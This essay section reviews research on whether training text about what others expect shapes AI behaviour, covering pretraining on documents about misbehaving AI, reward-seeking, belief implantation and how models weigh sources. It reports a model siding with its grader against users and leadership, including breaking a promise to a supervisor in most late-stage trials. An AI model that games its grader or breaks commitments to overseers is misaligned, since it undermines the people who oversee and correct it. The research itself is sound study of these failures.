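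| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the first two rows comes closest to testing the looking-glass question, because the removed text included what real people expect of AI. That text also included science fiction and technical papers on how AI systems fail, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from people's opinions.

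In the situations they covered, the added documents about well-behaved AI cut the odds of a bad choice by a factor of about eight, while those about badly behaved AI raised the odds by a factor of only 1.3. This difference has simpler explanations than a preference for flattery, which it might suggest in people. Ordinary text already contains plenty of alarming material about AI, so more of it adds little. The favorable documents also often described an AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose the good one.

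Post-training weakened the effects of pretraining but didn't remove them. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on favorable documents. But after post-training, the model trained on unfavorable documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Low expectations of AI therefore don't reliably produce a badly behaved assistant, even in an experiment designed to detect the effect.

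The study measured choices, so it did not test any of the predictions about self-descriptions. Isolating the effect of expectations would require added documents that describe what people think or want, but not what AI systems do.

### Whose wishes a model follows

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wrote documents of this kind for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader looks just like one that tries to help users. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards differ from what users want.

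The researchers generated thousands of memos, articles and other documents about what each party preferred. In some, the grader favored one way of writing a loop in code and users favored another. A second copy of the model received documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers left out AI systems that followed the preferences, so that the model couldn't just imitate them. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and in most cases it identified the right party.

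They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. The balance among those three changed much less.

The researchers also tested whether a model would keep a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then turned out to need it to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

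| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping what the grader and the leadership wanted changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early stage and about 70 at the late stage. Because both parties' wishes changed at once, these figures measure how much more the grader's wishes counted than the leadership's, not how strong either influence was alone.

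The experiment matters for the looking-glass hypothesis because the documents changed only what others supposedly wanted, and the model still responded to some parties more than others. It may also complicate the prediction that knowledgeable sources count for more. The grader gained influence while its scores determined how the model changed, and it didn't need to know more about the model than users or leadership did. Kenny and DePaulo similarly expected adults to be more open to the opinions of powerful people, and a grader has about as much power over a model as anyone could.

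But wanting a model to be honest is different from thinking that it *is* honest. Højmark and colleagues measured behavior rather than self-descriptions, and a model might keep a promise to satisfy the grader without describing itself as any more honest. To test self-descriptions, researchers could use the same method with documents in which developers find Juniper blunt and users find it gentle, then ask Juniper what it is like.

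Such a test would have to specify both opinions. An early version of the experiment failed because the researchers gave models documents about only one party's preferences. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The students in Kenny and DePaulo's studies similarly assumed that everyone saw them in much the same way. If Juniper reads only that its developers find it blunt, it may infer that users do too, and nobody could then tell whose opinion had affected its self-description.

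### Reliable sources

The Pangolin experiment came from *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023), which also tested whether a model learns which sources to trust. The researchers trained GPT-3 on contradictory descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description with no source, which matched one of the two outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

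The model repeated TechNews's account of the new chatbots 98 percent of the time when the unsourced descriptions had always matched TechNews, and 92 percent when they had matched it three times out of four. When the sources did not differ in reliability, it did so 60 percent of the time, not far from an even split. This supports the prediction about knowledgeable sources, and the material was at least about chatbots, but the model only had to recall the descriptions. Early tests of whether it would also *act* on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

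A later experiment seems to contradict this one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on thousands of documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to credit famous institutions, invented ones, or none. The credited source made no difference to how fully the model accepted the claim. Clear statements and consistency between documents mattered much more.

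The two results are compatible if a source's reliability matters mainly when sources disagree. GPT-3 was given conflicting accounts and evidence of which outlet was usually right, whereas the documents about cakes all agreed and came with no record of their sources' accuracy. If this explanation is right, expert reviewers should influence Juniper's self-description more than ordinary users do only where the two groups disagree and the training text indicates which group is usually right.

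*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models contradictory facts about invented people, places and organizations, with each fact attributed to a different source in the prompt. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models' answers usually matched these preferences, but significantly reversed them in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's account of whom it trusts therefore doesn't always match who influences it, as was also true of Schoeneman's students.

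In a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, described in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. They relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

Models also differ when the prompt states exactly how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source that was supposedly right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The table shows how often each model deferred to the wrong answer.

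| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the source's stated reliability, while Claude did so only when it was high. Qwen deferred about equally often to good and bad sources, and GPT seldom deferred to any. The results may not apply to self-descriptions, because these were quiz questions that a model may be able to answer without a source. Still, they suggest that the prediction about knowledgeable sources could be true of one model but not another.

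### Agreement and repetition

The prediction that shared expectations outweigh one person's depends on whether models can distinguish many people's opinions from one person's opinion repeated many times. They often seem unable to do this in prompts. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Additional training reduced this bias by up to 79 percent while keeping most of the original preferences.

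Training a model on identical copies of a text can have little effect. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, it acted on the descriptions at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without training. With 300 different wordings, the figure rose to 17 percent. Slocum and colleagues also found that more varied documents helped a model apply a false claim to indirectly related questions, although variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly.

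Another language model wrote all 300 versions of each description, so they contained no more evidence than the original sentence and did not show agreement between people. To separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of agreement, researchers would have to keep the wording equally varied and change only how many people supposedly held the opinion.

### Settled beliefs and passing ones

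Slocum and colleagues also found that false claims were harder to instill in a model the more they conflicted with its existing knowledge. They tested 24 claims, ranging from plausible news to an altered law of gravity. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most measures. This fits the prediction that unsettled self-descriptions should change more than settled ones, but the claims were about the world, not the model.

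The compliance objection is as serious for models as for people, and the same study suggests a way to address it. Juniper might call itself cold because a user has just called it cold, without changing its other answers or its behavior. Slocum and colleagues put false claims in the prompt of one version of a model and trained another version on the same claims. They then challenged both versions by telling the model that some of its training had been false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim. The models often abandoned claims from the prompt but kept most claims from training, except the most absurd. If self-descriptions work the same way, a user's opinion might change what Juniper says about itself only until someone questions it, while the same opinion repeated in varied forms throughout its training text could have a lasting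 effect.
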